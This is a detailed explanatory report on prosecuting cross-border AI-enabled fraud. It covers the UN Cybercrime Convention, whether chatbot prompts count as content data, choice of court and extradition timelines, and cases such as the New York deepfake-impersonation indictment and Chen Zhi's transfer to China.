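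The UN convention would matter most between countries that have no MLA treaty. Its detailed procedures apply only where no such treaty exists, unless both states choose to use them, so it would change little between Canada and the United States. Between Canada and Cambodia, it could provide a legal basis for a request that would otherwise depend on another UN treaty or on goodwill. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists Canada, France and Cambodia as signatories in its entry *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*. Singapore was not on the list as of 1 September 2026.

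The convention would require member states to let their police order the preservation and production of data, search computers and intercept communications. Member states would also have to run a contact point around the clock, preserve data for one another for at least 60 days, and share electronic evidence of the crimes in the convention and of any other crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The convention requires states to answer mutual legal assistance requests "as soon as possible" but sets no number of days. It gives no state the right to act on another's territory.

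The convention's text does not mention AI-based crimes or deepfakes, although Fathima writes that it addresses both. It does require states to criminalise deception through a computer system that causes a loss of property, which would cover the fraud against Helen whether or not the voice was a clone. The convention also sets 90 days as the maximum for a single order to preserve specified data, with renewals allowed. Meduza misreads this as a requirement that states be able to store intercepted traffic for at least 90 days.

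The UN Cybercrime Convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. On 4 December 2026, it had 96 signatories and three ratifications (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Qatar ratified in February, and Azerbaijan and Vietnam in April. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025, *From Budapest to Hanoi*) expected the process to take several years, and the pace of the first 13 months gives no reason to expect it to go faster.

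Vietnam ratified the convention early but declared that the convention does not apply directly in its legal system. It said it would carry out the provisions through cooperation agreements and reciprocity, so a Canadian request to Vietnam might still depend on a separate arrangement.

The three largest powers in the debate have taken different positions:

- The United States has not signed. It can do so until 31 December 2026 and could still accede later.
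- China signed on the opening day, 25 October 2025, but has not ratified. It wants a protocol with more offences.
- Russia proposed the treaty and also signed on the opening day. Meduza reported in August that the government would send it to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations that it had not yet disclosed.

### The human rights dispute

Critics fear that repressive governments would use the UN cybercrime treaty to pursue opponents abroad. Techdirt's *UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024) argues that these governments are unlikely to share data about crimes by their own nationals but are eager for data on dissidents from companies in democracies, and that the treaty would give their demands a "veneer of international authorization". In Just Security, Alexander Seger, who used to run the Council of Europe committee on the Budapest Convention, called Russia the biggest source of cybercrime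 and urged democratic governments to stay alert to its motives.

Supporters reply that a democracy can refuse such a request. They can point to the clause on political persecution, dual criminality as a ground for refusal, and a general rule against reading the convention as permitting the suppression of human rights. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) describes how Iran forced votes on removing several of these protections at the end of the negotiations and lost every one. Russia had also wanted the treaty to cover extremism and "discrediting the authorities", but the final list of offences includes neither.

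Critics' objections to the details are stronger. National law determines whether an offence meets the four-year threshold, so a government can turn criticism into a "serious crime" by raising the penalty. Independent review of surveillance powers is required only "as appropriate" and under domestic law. Companies may also have to keep preservation orders secret, so the person whose data the police want may not know there is an order to challenge.

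The safeguards therefore depend heavily on who receives the request. French officials can refuse a request for a dissident's chatbot history if they recognise its political purpose, which may be difficult when the requesting government accuses the dissident of fraud. The right to refuse offers no protection when both governments punish criticism. Such governments can already help each other, though, so the treaty adds danger mostly through requests to democracies whose officials are too busy or too trusting to check them.

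The dispute matters for fraud victims because the countries with the worst scam centres are often outside the Budapest Convention. A treaty limited to governments with strong courts would reach fewer of the operators. But a government that signs a broader treaty may still be unwilling to search a compound whose owners have powerful friends.

### The January 2027 meeting

Governments are due to meet in Vienna from 18 to 29 January 2027 to discuss a supplementary protocol, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Draft EU submission in view of the formal session* (2026). They disagree about the meeting's purpose. A Russian Foreign Ministry official said negotiations on the protocol would begin there, according to РАПСИ's *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026). Propp describes it as a meeting to consider negotiating one. The United States argued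 that protocol talks were premature because the convention was untested and not in force, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* (2026). The United States wanted the committee to decide first whether a protocol was needed.

Procedure is another obstacle. Talks in January 2026 on the rules for the convention's future meetings ended without agreement. GI-TOC, a research network that studies organised crime, reported that governments would have to settle those rules before discussing a protocol.

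Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, explain that China's proposal seeks to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information using AI. Under the proposal, companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services could also be liable if they knew or should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI along with extremism, public disorder and many other subjects, and would extend electronic surveillance and online undercover work.

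China's first idea goes far beyond fraud, since spreading false information need not cost anyone money. It would also be easy to use against journalists and political opponents. The second idea could reach the platform that sold Helen's operator his advertisement.

The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. Britain wants a new offence only if the convention is insufficient and other treaties leave a real gap. Anjum and Abdalla add that the convention's existing offences can already apply to crimes committed with AI. That seems right, at least for financial impersonation. If fraud is already an offence in both countries, a separate AI offence would not make a company's records easier to get.

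No protocol is close to adoption. The convention must have at least 60 parties before they can consider one, and it has three. If the parties could not reach a consensus, adoption would need a two-thirds vote. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

### Are AI prompts and outputs "content"?

Most of these instruments distinguish content, meaning what somebody wrote or received, from account details and traffic data such as login times. Their drafters were thinking mainly of emails, calls and stored files. When Helen's operator asks a chatbot for a fund licence, he is writing to a machine, so some rules on communications may not apply. No court appears to have settled this under any of the international instruments.

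| Instrument | Are prompts and outputs content? | What police would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| US law | Probably | A warrant |
| CLOUD Act agreements | Probably; they also cover data that a company processes for a user | A direct order, subject to independent review |
| EU e-Evidence rules | Yes, if the rules cover the provider | An order from a judge |
| Budapest Convention | Probably; its text has no definition of content | An MLA request |
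| Second Additional Protocol | Probably | An MLA request, except in an emergency |
| UN convention | Yes, on the most natural reading | An MLA request |

The UN convention's definition of content data most clearly covers AI prompts and answers. It covers data about the substance of what a computer system transfers, including text, images and audio, and a prompt travels to the provider's servers before an answer comes back. *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, from the SIRIUS Project, an EU programme that helps investigators obtain electronic evidence, notes that the convention's broad term "electronic data" is new. Neither the definition of that term nor the definition of content data requires a human at both ends of the exchange.

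It is less clear whether an AI company counts as a "service provider". The treaty texts compared in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Chart UN Cybercrime Convention Budapest Convention and Second Additional Protocol* (2025) define the term to include companies that let users communicate through a computer system, or that store or process data for such a service or its users. A chatbot company might argue that its customers communicate with nobody. That argument would not protect the French provider from a French order for the prompts, because both conventions require states to be able to order any person on their territory to produce data. It could matter for a Canadian order to a company abroad, because both conventions let a state demand account details, but not prompts, from a service provider that offers its services in that state's territory.

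The e-Evidence rules are less certain to apply, for a similar reason. They cover services that let users communicate with one another or that have storing users' data as a defining feature. There is a good case that a chatbot that keeps years of searchable conversations is the second kind, and a weaker case for an API that processes a prompt and deletes it after 30 days. If the rules did not apply, the judge in Madrid could use the European Investigation Order, an older EU procedure that normally allows up to 120 days.

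US law is also unsettled. Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect messages in transit and data that customers store or process remotely. Some of the Act's protections apply only if the provider does no more than process the data on the customer's behalf, and an AI company that uses prompts to train its models or screen for abuse may be doing more than that. In practice, OpenAI has treated prompts and outputs as content and asked US authorities to get a warrant.

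Other records are harder to classify. The time and length of each exchange look like traffic data. A safety system's note that an account "appears to be running an investment scam" is the company's own analysis, though it reveals what the customer wrote. Police who ask only for "messages" may not receive the note, so they should name it separately in their request.

If prompts count as content, the records most likely to show the operator's intent are among the hardest to get and the first to disappear. Police may obtain the operator's account details within weeks, but need a judge's approval and several more months to get the prompts. Their preservation request should name the prompts, outputs, uploaded files and deleted conversations, because a provider asked to preserve "account records" may keep only the customer file.

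The French company's customer may also be another business. Many apps send their users' prompts to an AI provider and pay for the service under a single account. If Helen's operator used such an app, the French records may identify only its developer. Police would then have to send another request, perhaps to a sixth country, to find out which of the app's users wrote to Helen.

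## Choosing charges, a court and a route to extradition

If the foreign companies answer in time, Canadian police may have a name for Helen's operator. Prosecutors must then decide which country should try him, what to charge him with and how to get him into court. Each choice limits the others, because dual criminality restricts the charges that can support an extradition.

### Which country prosecutes

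Several countries can usually claim jurisdiction over a cross-border fraud. They include any country where a substantial part of the crime or its harm occurred, and often the suspect's home country. In *Libman* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed the trial of a man accused of running a telephone sales fraud from Toronto, although the buyers were in the United States and had sent their money to Central America. The court required a "real and substantial link" with Canada. Helen's case has one because the operator deceived her in Canada and took her money from a Canadian bank.

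| Possible court | Link to the case | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The victim and her loss | Helen and her bank can easily give evidence | Another country must surrender the operator |
| Cambodia | The place he worked from | The devices and the other workers are there | Prosecutors would need evidence from four other countries, and the will to act |
| Singapore | The exchange account | The payment records are there | Laundering is probably the only realistic charge |
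| The operator's home country, if different | His citizenship | It can try him even if it does not surrender its citizens | The victim, witnesses and devices are all elsewhere |

Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors in different countries work together, publishes guidelines for choosing which country should prosecute. Under these guidelines, prosecutors start with the country where most of the crime occurred, then consider where the suspects, witnesses and evidence are and what the victims need. They should not choose a country because its sentences are harsher. The guidelines are not binding, and outside Europe the decision probably depends most on which country can take the suspect into custody.

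Without an agreement, two countries may try the same person for the same fraud. Within the EU, a final judgment in one member state generally bars another trial for the same acts. No such rule applies worldwide, and US courts allow a prosecution even after a foreign trial. Extradition treaties give some protection, since a country normally refuses to surrender someone it has already tried for the same conduct. But if Singapore convicted Helen's operator of a minor laundering offence, he could oppose extradition to Canada by arguing that its larger case covered the same conduct.

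Prosecutors can settle these questions early through a joint investigation team, which authorities in two or more countries set up by written agreement to work on one case for a fixed period. Members share evidence directly, without a new mutual legal assistance request for each item. Officers from abroad can often attend a search, but local officers carry it out. French and Dutch investigators used such a team in 2020 to share messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals. Canada and France could form one for Helen's case if France opened its own investigation. Cambodia would be a more useful member but would be harder to recruit.

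### The New York case

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. The prosecutors allege that the three men and their accomplices used AI to impersonate chief executives and lawyers and took more than $129 million from companies in the United States and elsewhere. No court has tested these allegations.

The alleged fraud ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). It often began with an email to a company's accounting department in the chief executive's name, asking for help with a confidential deal. The fraudsters followed up with a phone or video call, using AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face (Associated Press, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys*, 2026). The caller then referred the employee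 to another member of the group, who impersonated a lawyer at a major international firm and gave the payment instructions.

The second impersonation probably made the fraud much more convincing, because the employee seemed to be getting independent confirmation. Prosecutors say Soall mainly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", with lines meant to stop employees discussing the deal with colleagues.

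In October 2024 an employee of one target, a New York investment firm, authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department blocked it (Edelson, 2026, *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*).

Other companies sent money to accounts in Austria, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain, China, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The group then allegedly converted the money into cryptocurrency. Prosecutors say Hazan and Sheetrit laundered the proceeds, and quote Hazan as boasting that he had laundered more than $400 million in three years.

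Prosecutors itemised the losses of only six companies, including two hospital systems and a pet food company. The largest loss was $11.6 million, from a British financial technology company. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) adds the six losses up to about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. None of the six companies is based in New York, but the investment firm that blocked its payment may be one of the case's links to the city. A single federal case can cover victims in many states as well as the British company.

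### "Super intelligence" and the missing tools

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) never uses the term "artificial intelligence" because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "AI" with "super intelligence". His science adviser had 60 days to write a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The wording is unrelated to how advanced the fraudsters' software was. But Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) explains that outside the government, the term typically refers to a hypothetical intelligence beyond human abilities. Readers of the announcement could easily think that the men had something much more powerful than a voice cloner.

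Prosecutors claim to have reached the level of named people in the attribution scheme used earlier. They have not publicly named any program, model or AI provider, explained how the imitation worked, or released a forensic test of any call. Soall's alleged script is evidence of deception whether or not software changed the caller's voice.

### Why ordinary charges usually suffice

Each man faces seven counts, none of which requires prosecutors to prove that AI was used: wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, two counts of aggravated identity theft, two counts of money laundering, and conspiracy to launder money.

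Wire fraud means using electronic communications across state or national borders in a scheme to obtain money by deception. Either a cloned voice or a good human mimic can deceive an employee, so the charge can succeed even if an expert cannot tell which it was. The scheme does not have to work, so prosecutors can use the $2.85 million transfer that the New York firm blocked.

Aggravated identity theft means using a real person's identity while committing certain other crimes, and it adds two years to the sentence. It fits the impersonation of real executives and lawyers. *United States of America v. Ahmed Hossam Eldin Elbadawy*, the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of alleged members of a cybercriminal group that targeted large companies, also combines wire-fraud conspiracy with aggravated identity theft. In Helen's case, Canada's offence of identity fraud could cover the newsreader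 but not the adviser, because the adviser does not exist.

Prosecutors can bring money-laundering charges against people who never spoke to a victim. Zheng Zhao, whom the Netherlands extradited to the United States in October, faces only one count, conspiracy to commit money laundering. Prosecutors say he helped move money from Cambodian investment scams through a bank in the Bahamas. They have to prove that he knowingly joined in the laundering, but not that he wrote any of the messages to victims.

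A separate deepfake offence could still fill some gaps by punishing somebody who makes a fake endorsement even if nobody has paid yet, and by treating the newsreader as a victim in her own right. Pennsylvania made "digital forgery" a crime in 2025 and treats it as a felony when the aim is fraud. But the maximum sentence for that felony is seven years, against 20 for federal wire fraud, so the new offence adds little punishment when a victim has already lost money.

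Charging an offence specific to deepfakes gives the defence more to dispute than charging fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that the recording was synthetic, and voice detectors make many more mistakes on audio that has passed through a call. The charge could also fail the dual criminality test for extradition, which requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Judges normally compare the conduct rather than the names of the offences, so using a deepfake to steal money should qualify as fraud almost anywhere. Publishing somebody's synthetic likeness without consent might not be a crime in the other country.

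Under the rule of specialty, the receiving country may try a suspect only for the offences covered by the surrender, unless the surrendering country agrees to others. Prosecutors therefore cannot restore a rejected charge after he arrives without that country's agreement. It is safer to charge fraud and describe the use of AI in the facts, where it can still influence the sentence.

### How long extradition takes

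The requesting country often begins by asking for a provisional arrest, sometimes through an INTERPOL red notice. This is a request to police worldwide to find and hold a suspect, but it is not an arrest warrant. The full request follows, usually with the charges, a summary of the evidence and proof of identity. A court checks that police have the right person, that the conduct is a crime in both countries and that nothing in the treaty bars surrender. A minister usually makes the final decision, and the suspect may be able to appeal both decisions.

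Spanish police arrested Soall on 17 June 2026 and Hazan on 5 August, and British police arrested Sheetrit on 7 September. All three extradition requests were pending when prosecutors announced the charges, and neither country appears to have extradited any of them since. Spain does extradite fraud suspects to the United States, and in June it sent Abdellah Belmili, an Algerian accused of selling phishing kits, according to SC Media's *Algerian man extradited from Spain, charged with running cybercrime operation* (2026).

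Sheetrit may have another argument in Britain. A judge there can block extradition if a substantial part of the alleged crime took place in the UK and a trial in the requesting country would not be in the interests of justice. The largest itemised loss was British, and some of the lawyers were supposedly British too. Where Sheetrit himself acted matters more, but prosecutors have not made that public.

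Zhao's case took about 14 months from charge to court. US prosecutors charged him in August 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Dutch police extradite Chinese national accused of laundering Cambodian investment scam funds*), and he appeared before a Californian judge on 23 October 2026. That includes the time it took to find and arrest him, so the Dutch proceedings were probably shorter. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Extradited for Alleged Role in Multimillion-Dollar Cryptocurrency Scam* (2026) reports 174 American victims and more than $36.9 million in transfers. It describes fake trading websites and messages on dating services, but does not allege that anybody used AI.

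The process took much longer in South Africa. In 2021, police in Cape Town arrested a group of men on suspicion of romance fraud against American women, in a case that does not appear to involve AI. The men were due to be handed to the FBI in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Suspects accused of swindling American women out of $6 million*. That wait of about five years is longer than the prison sentences of 51 and 46 months that two men in the Zhao scheme received.

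Extradition from Africa can be quick. Ghana arrested the influencer Frederick Kumi in December 2025, and he was in US custody by the following July. He is accused of using AI-made identities to take $8 million from elderly Americans, according to the South Korean newspaper 서울신문's *뭐해?” “심심하다” 노인들 설레게 한 ‘문자’…120억 뜯었다* (2026).

| Suspects | Held in | AI use | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
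| Korean couple | Cambodia | Deepfakes alleged | Extradition request to return | About 3 months |
| Kumi | Ghana | AI-made identities alleged | Arrest to surrender | At most about 7 months |
| Zhao | Netherlands | None alleged | Charge to US court appearance | About 14 months |
| Romance-fraud suspects | South Africa | None apparent | Arrest to surrender | About 5 years |
| Soall | Spain | Voice and video imitation alleged | Arrest to 5 December 2026, still pending | 171 days |
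| Hazan | Spain | The same | The same | 122 days |
| Sheetrit | United Kingdom | The same | The same | 89 days |

The periods start at different points, so they are only a rough guide to which country is fastest. Judging by them, the New York case does not seem unusually slow so far.

### The couple in Cambodia

The Korean case has the clearest public evidence of deepfakes, and the couple at its centre returned home unusually quickly. In April 2025, police in Ulsan, South Korea, announced the arrest of 45 members of a romance fraud ring that had taken 12 billion won, then about $8 million. The ring used AI-generated faces for its invented suitors, even on video calls, and police released footage of one of the calls (Asia Business Daily's *The True Identity of the '34-Year-Old Beauty' Who Stole 12 Billion Won*).

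On 21 October 2025, South Korean officials asked Cambodia to extradite the couple accused of running the operation (Asia Business Daily, *Ministry of Justice Requests Extradition of Couple*). The couple arrived in South Korea on a chartered flight on 23 January 2026 with 71 other suspects (Connor, 2026, *South Korea brings home 73 scam suspects from Cambodia*). A presidential spokesperson said the couple had defrauded 104 people and were believed to have had plastic surgery to avoid police (Chronicle.lu, 2026).

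Asia Business Daily dates the start of the fraud to March 2024, while BrokersView's *South Korean Couple Extradited from Cambodia* (2026) gives March 2021. The later date is more plausible because it comes from coverage of the extradition request. By February 2026, police had referred the couple to prosecutors for aggravated fraud and were still looking for 26 other suspects.

No verdict against the couple appears to be public. In December 2026 an appeal court in Ulsan upheld sentences of six and a half years and three years for two members of a Cambodian romance fraud ring, according to 이 (2026), in *[단독] “공범 이름 알렸다” 감형 주장했지만...100억원 로맨스스캠 조직원, 항소심서도 실형*. The ring had taken more than 10 billion won, but it is not clear whether this was the couple's ring.

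Choosing a court was easy here because the victims and suspects were South Korean and police in Ulsan had already investigated. The suspects' quick return also followed months of political pressure. It may not have been an ordinary extradition, since flying many suspects back together looks more like deportation, in which a country removes foreigners under its immigration law. Deportation can be much faster, but it gives suspects fewer chances to challenge the case against them.

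### Where requests fail

Weak identification can send the wrong person to trial. In 2016, Sudan extradited an Eritrean man to Italy because officials believed he was a notorious people smuggler. Three years later, an Italian court concluded that he was the wrong man. Deepfakes increase this risk because victims cannot recognise a fraudster whose face they have never seen. The Korean victims' descriptions of the woman on the screen would not help a judge identify anybody in the ring.

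Investigators therefore need evidence that ties a real person to the accounts. In Belmili's case, for example, US investigators say he put his personal information into early versions of his phishing kit and used his personal email to research hacking tools.

A correctly identified suspect can still go free if the extradition papers are late or defective. Treaties commonly give the requesting country 40 to 60 days after a provisional arrest to deliver the full request, and a court may release the suspect if that country misses the deadline. In November 2026, Spain's National Court released a man wanted by the United States in a terrorism-financing case because of translation errors in the extradition request, according to El Español's *España pone en libertad al hijo de la décima fortuna de EEUU* (2026). The court took his passport and barred him from leaving the country, but a fraud suspect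 with several identities and a lot of cryptocurrency might easily evade those conditions.

Some countries do not extradite their own citizens. Soall has Spanish and British nationality, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis charged in international AI fraud, money laundering scheme*, and Spain's treaty with the United States allows Spain to extradite its citizens but does not require it to. Sheetrit is a dual Israeli-Emirati national, according to the same article. The Emirates do not extradite their citizens, and Israel normally extradites a resident citizen only if he can serve any sentence in Israel. Arresting Hazan and Sheetrit in Europe avoided both restrictions. Prosecutors keep indictments sealed until suspects travel partly for this reason.

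When a country refuses to extradite a suspect because they are its citizen, many treaties require it to consider prosecuting them instead. The requesting country then has to send its evidence abroad and persuade foreign prosecutors to use it.

### Workers who were forced to take part

Police who raid a scam centre may arrest both managers and captives. South Korean officials estimated in 2025 that more than 1,000 of their citizens were working in Cambodian compounds "voluntarily or involuntarily", according to DW. One Korean student died there after reportedly being forced to work in a compound. Authorities said his captors had tortured and beaten him (Newsday).

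A worker who accepted a job offer can still be a trafficking victim. Under the UN's trafficking protocol, consent does not count if the recruiter obtained it by deception or coercion. The protocol does not exempt victims from punishment for what they did in captivity, but a Council of Europe convention requires its members to allow for an exemption when victims had no choice. A Southeast Asian convention that covers Cambodia requires governments only to consider one. These protections normally apply only to crimes connected with the trafficking, so a worker who was free to leave and stayed for a share of the profits might not qualify.

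Investigators should ask who held the worker's passport, what happened to people who refused, whether the worker could leave, and whether the worker owed the managers money. The answers may change, because some captives later become supervisors. AI providers' records may also contain traces of debts and escape attempts, like those OpenAI found, which could support a defendant's claim of coercion. A preservation request should therefore also cover evidence that helps the suspect.

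Mass returns make this sorting harder. The 73 people on the January flight went to police stations when they landed, and a captive who arrives as a suspect may be afraid to describe what happened. One court has since sentenced 46 members of a telephone fraud ring returned from Cambodia to between 20 months and 10 years (Asia Business Daily's *46 Voice Phishing Ring Members Repatriated from Cambodia Sentenced to Prison*). Another gave ten people from the January flight or similar returns that month between five and nine years (김, 2026, *‘캄보디아 노쇼 사기’ 국내 송환 조직원 10명 5~9년 징역형*). The range of sentences suggests that judges distinguished between roles, but it doesn't show that anybody checked properly for coercion.

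Prosecutors can also charge the people who supply the workers. In October 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a 26-year-old man to 10 years for handing an acquaintance over to a Cambodian ring, which confined the acquaintance. The sentence was longer than prosecutors had requested, according to Financial News' *Man in His 20s Sentenced to 10 Years for Handing Acquaintance Over* (2025).

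## Pursuing suspects in a rival state

Suppose Helen's operator leaves Cambodia before anyone arrests him and flies home to China, where he is a citizen. Canada could still charge him, but China would not surrender him, and Chinese police would decide whether anyone searched his computer. China would be a rival state in this case, meaning one whose political relations with the victim's state make arrest, extradition or evidence sharing unreliable. Rival states sometimes work together against fraud, mostly when both gain and neither has to hand over its own citizens.

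### What the law allows

The United States, China and Russia have more agreements with one another than their relations might suggest:

| Countries | Mutual legal assistance | Extradition treaty | Surrender of own citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Agreement in force since 2001 | None | China forbids it; US law allows it under a treaty |
| United States and Russia | Treaty in force since 2002 | None | Russia's constitution forbids it; US law allows it under a treaty |
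| China and Russia | Treaty in force since 1993 | In force since 1997 | Both refuse |

Canada also has evidence treaties with China and Russia, and an extradition treaty with neither.

Like the UN convention, the evidence agreements allow refusals on security grounds. Since 2018, Chinese law has also barred anyone in China from providing evidence for a foreign criminal case without official approval. If Helen's "adviser" had run on a Chinese chatbot, the company operating it could not lawfully have sent the prompts directly to Canadian police.

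China can extradite a foreigner without a treaty if the other country promises to do the same in return. The United States can rarely make that promise, because its law generally requires a treaty before it surrenders anybody. It did have an extradition agreement with Hong Kong, but suspended it in 2020 after Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. Hong Kong responded by also suspending their agreement on sharing evidence. These suspensions matter for fraud cases because so much stolen money passes through Hong Kong's banks.

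China and Russia can both try their citizens at home for crimes committed abroad, so a trial there is legally possible in most cases if the suspect's government wants one.

### Why a government does not act

A government may fail to arrest a fraudster for several reasons, and a response that suits one may be useless against another.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Response most likely to help |
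|---|---|---|
| Inability: police lack the skills, money or control of the area | Scam centres on land that a militia holds | Training, equipment, joint operations |
| Unwillingness: the government could act but has other priorities | Ignored requests; raids only on groups that rob its own citizens | Offering something in return; diplomatic pressure |
| Protection: officials shield the fraudsters for money or favours | Bribe records; warnings before raids | Going around those officials; arrests in other countries |
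| Direct involvement: the government orders the fraud or takes the proceeds | Orders, quotas, payments to the state | Arresting helpers elsewhere; public attribution |

All four look much the same from abroad because none leads to arrests. They can also exist together in one state. One ministry may protect a scam centre while another sincerely tries to close it, so evidence that a police officer took a bribe does not show that the government ordered the fraud.

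### When international law holds a state responsible

The UN's International Law Commission set out the main rules on state responsibility in 2001, and courts largely treat them as binding custom. A state is responsible for what its organs do, including its police and intelligence services. It is responsible for what private people do only in limited circumstances, mainly when they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or when it later adopts their conduct as its own.

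The International Court of Justice has set a high threshold for state control. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not hold Washington responsible for all their abuses, because that would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. A government that tolerates a scam centre, or even collects rent from it, has far less involvement than effective control requires.

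A bribed police officer who uses his position to warn a scam centre about a raid may legally be acting for the state, even though he is breaking its laws. His warning could then count as the state's act, but the fraud itself would still be the fraudsters' act. The accusing government must also show that the conduct broke an international obligation, and it is not obvious which obligation a state breaks by cheating a private person out of her savings.

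A separate argument is that states must stop serious harm from leaving their territory. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters. The court said a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. On this view, Cambodia would have to take reasonable steps against a scam compound once it knew about it, but would not have to prevent every scam.

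Governments disagree about whether this duty applies online. France, Germany and the Netherlands have said it does. Britain, the United States and Israel have doubted that state practice supports a binding rule, which makes it harder for the two of them whose citizens lose heavily to scam centres to invoke the duty. A UN expert group included only a voluntary version in 2015. Lawyers can also dispute whether defrauding individuals violates the rights of their state. The UN's trafficking protocol is a stronger legal basis for a claim against a country such as Cambodia, which has agreed to punish trafficking and take measures to prevent it.

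### The Dubai operation

In April 2026, Dubai Police, the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security took part in an operation that led to at least 276 arrests and closed at least nine scam centres. Dubai made 275 of the arrests and Thai police made one, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026). Gulf Today (2026) reported that Dubai Police named the operation Tri-Force Sentinel and said it had struck three syndicates, whose members came mainly from Southeast Asia.

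Chinese state television called the Dubai operation the first of its kind among China, the US and the UAE, according to DVB's *China, US, UAE police arrest 276 telecom fraud suspects in Dubai*. Zhou's *US and China in ‘unprecedented’ cooperation against scam centres in Dubai* reports that the FBI's director called the cooperation "unprecedented".

US prosecutors in San Diego charged six people, two of whom are fugitives. The prosecutors accuse Thet Min Nyi, a Burmese national, of managing scam compounds and recruiting for a group called the Ko Thet Company. He and one of the fugitives face charges of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. Three Indonesians and the other fugitive face a wire fraud conspiracy charge over two other groups, Sanduo Group and Giant Company.

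The suspects allegedly befriended or romanced victims and then steered them to fake cryptocurrency platforms. The IRS announcement contains no allegation that anyone used AI. The operation is evidence that rivals can cooperate against impersonation fraud, but it has not tested whether they can share the logs or voice evidence that an AI case might need.

Several conditions probably made it possible. The suspects were in a third country whose police were willing to arrest them. None of the four named defendants in custody was American or Chinese, so neither government had to surrender a citizen. Dubai ran its own parallel investigation, so the FBI did not depend on China for its case. Meta supplied information that US officials called critical. teiss, a security news site, also reports that the agencies shared intelligence in real time.

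Political timing also helped. The raids came shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing, and Zhou noted that more coordination against scam networks could be on the agenda there. Cooperation that depends on a summit may end the next time the two governments have a dispute.

It is still unclear which country will end up with custody of most of the people arrested. The US Justice Department did not explain the status of those arrested in Dubai, according to The Record's *US, China partner on scam center takedown in Dubai*. Three of the four named US defendants were held in Dubai, and the United States does not appear to have an extradition treaty with the Emirates, though China does. The fourth was in Thailand, which has a treaty with the United States. The other 272 people have no publicly announced US charges, and the Emirates might try them, deport them or send them to China. Some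 may be trafficking victims, and their treatment could depend heavily on what the Emirates decides.

### Chen Zhi, wanted in New York and held in China

Chen Zhi founded Prince Group, one of Cambodia's largest conglomerates. In October 2025, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing him of directing at least ten forced-labour scam compounds and laundering the profits. Chen denies the charges of wire fraud conspiracy and money laundering conspiracy, which carry up to 40 years in prison.

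The US Department of Justice's *United States of America against Chen Zhi* (2025) alleges that two facilities used 1,250 phones to run 76,000 social media accounts, or about 61 per phone. Staff had instructions to choose profile photographs of women who were not "too beautiful", so that the accounts would seem genuine. Prosecutors do not allege that any of this involved AI, so the case is poor evidence of how much AI contributes to scam-centre fraud.

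In the indictment, prosecutors also accuse some Chinese officials of protecting the group, though they do not claim that Beijing ordered or ran the scams. They say an officer of the Ministry of Public Security told one of Chen's associates in May 2023 that he could get people "off the hook", and the associate offered to take care of the officer's son. Chen allegedly boasted of paying the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, for warnings of police action.

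On 6 January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China. Its interior ministry said it had acted at China's request after a joint investigation lasting several months, and that it had revoked his Cambodian citizenship, according to Reuters' *Cambodia arrests, extradites alleged scam tycoon Chen Zhi to China* (2026). Revoking his citizenship removed a possible obstacle to handing him over. Cambodia has an extradition treaty with China but none with the United States.

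Chen had advised Prime Minister Hun Manet and his father, former leader Hun Sen. DW reported that Hun Manet denied colluding with Chen and said the government "did not know that he was the kingpin".

Jacob Sims, a researcher on transnational crime at Harvard, told The Record that taking Chen before Western prosecutors could act let Beijing manage the case within its own political system and kept "broader elite complicity" out of a US courtroom. Analysts quoted in The Star's *'Sever the chain'* (2026) also pointed to public anger in China, since the scammers had originally targeted mostly Chinese speakers. Both explanations are plausible. Chen is now being investigated by the same ministry whose officers allegedly protected him.

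China at first suspected Chen Zhi of illegal gambling operations, fraud, illegal business activities and concealing criminal proceeds, according to *China brings back alleged gambling, fraud kingpin from Cambodia* (Yang, 2026). Chinese authorities formally arrested him on 6 July. By then prosecutors had dropped the concealment count and added copyright infringement and intentional injury, according to *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026). The injury charge can carry the death penalty in the most serious cases. No trial appears to have begun.

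### Who owns the 127,271 bitcoin?

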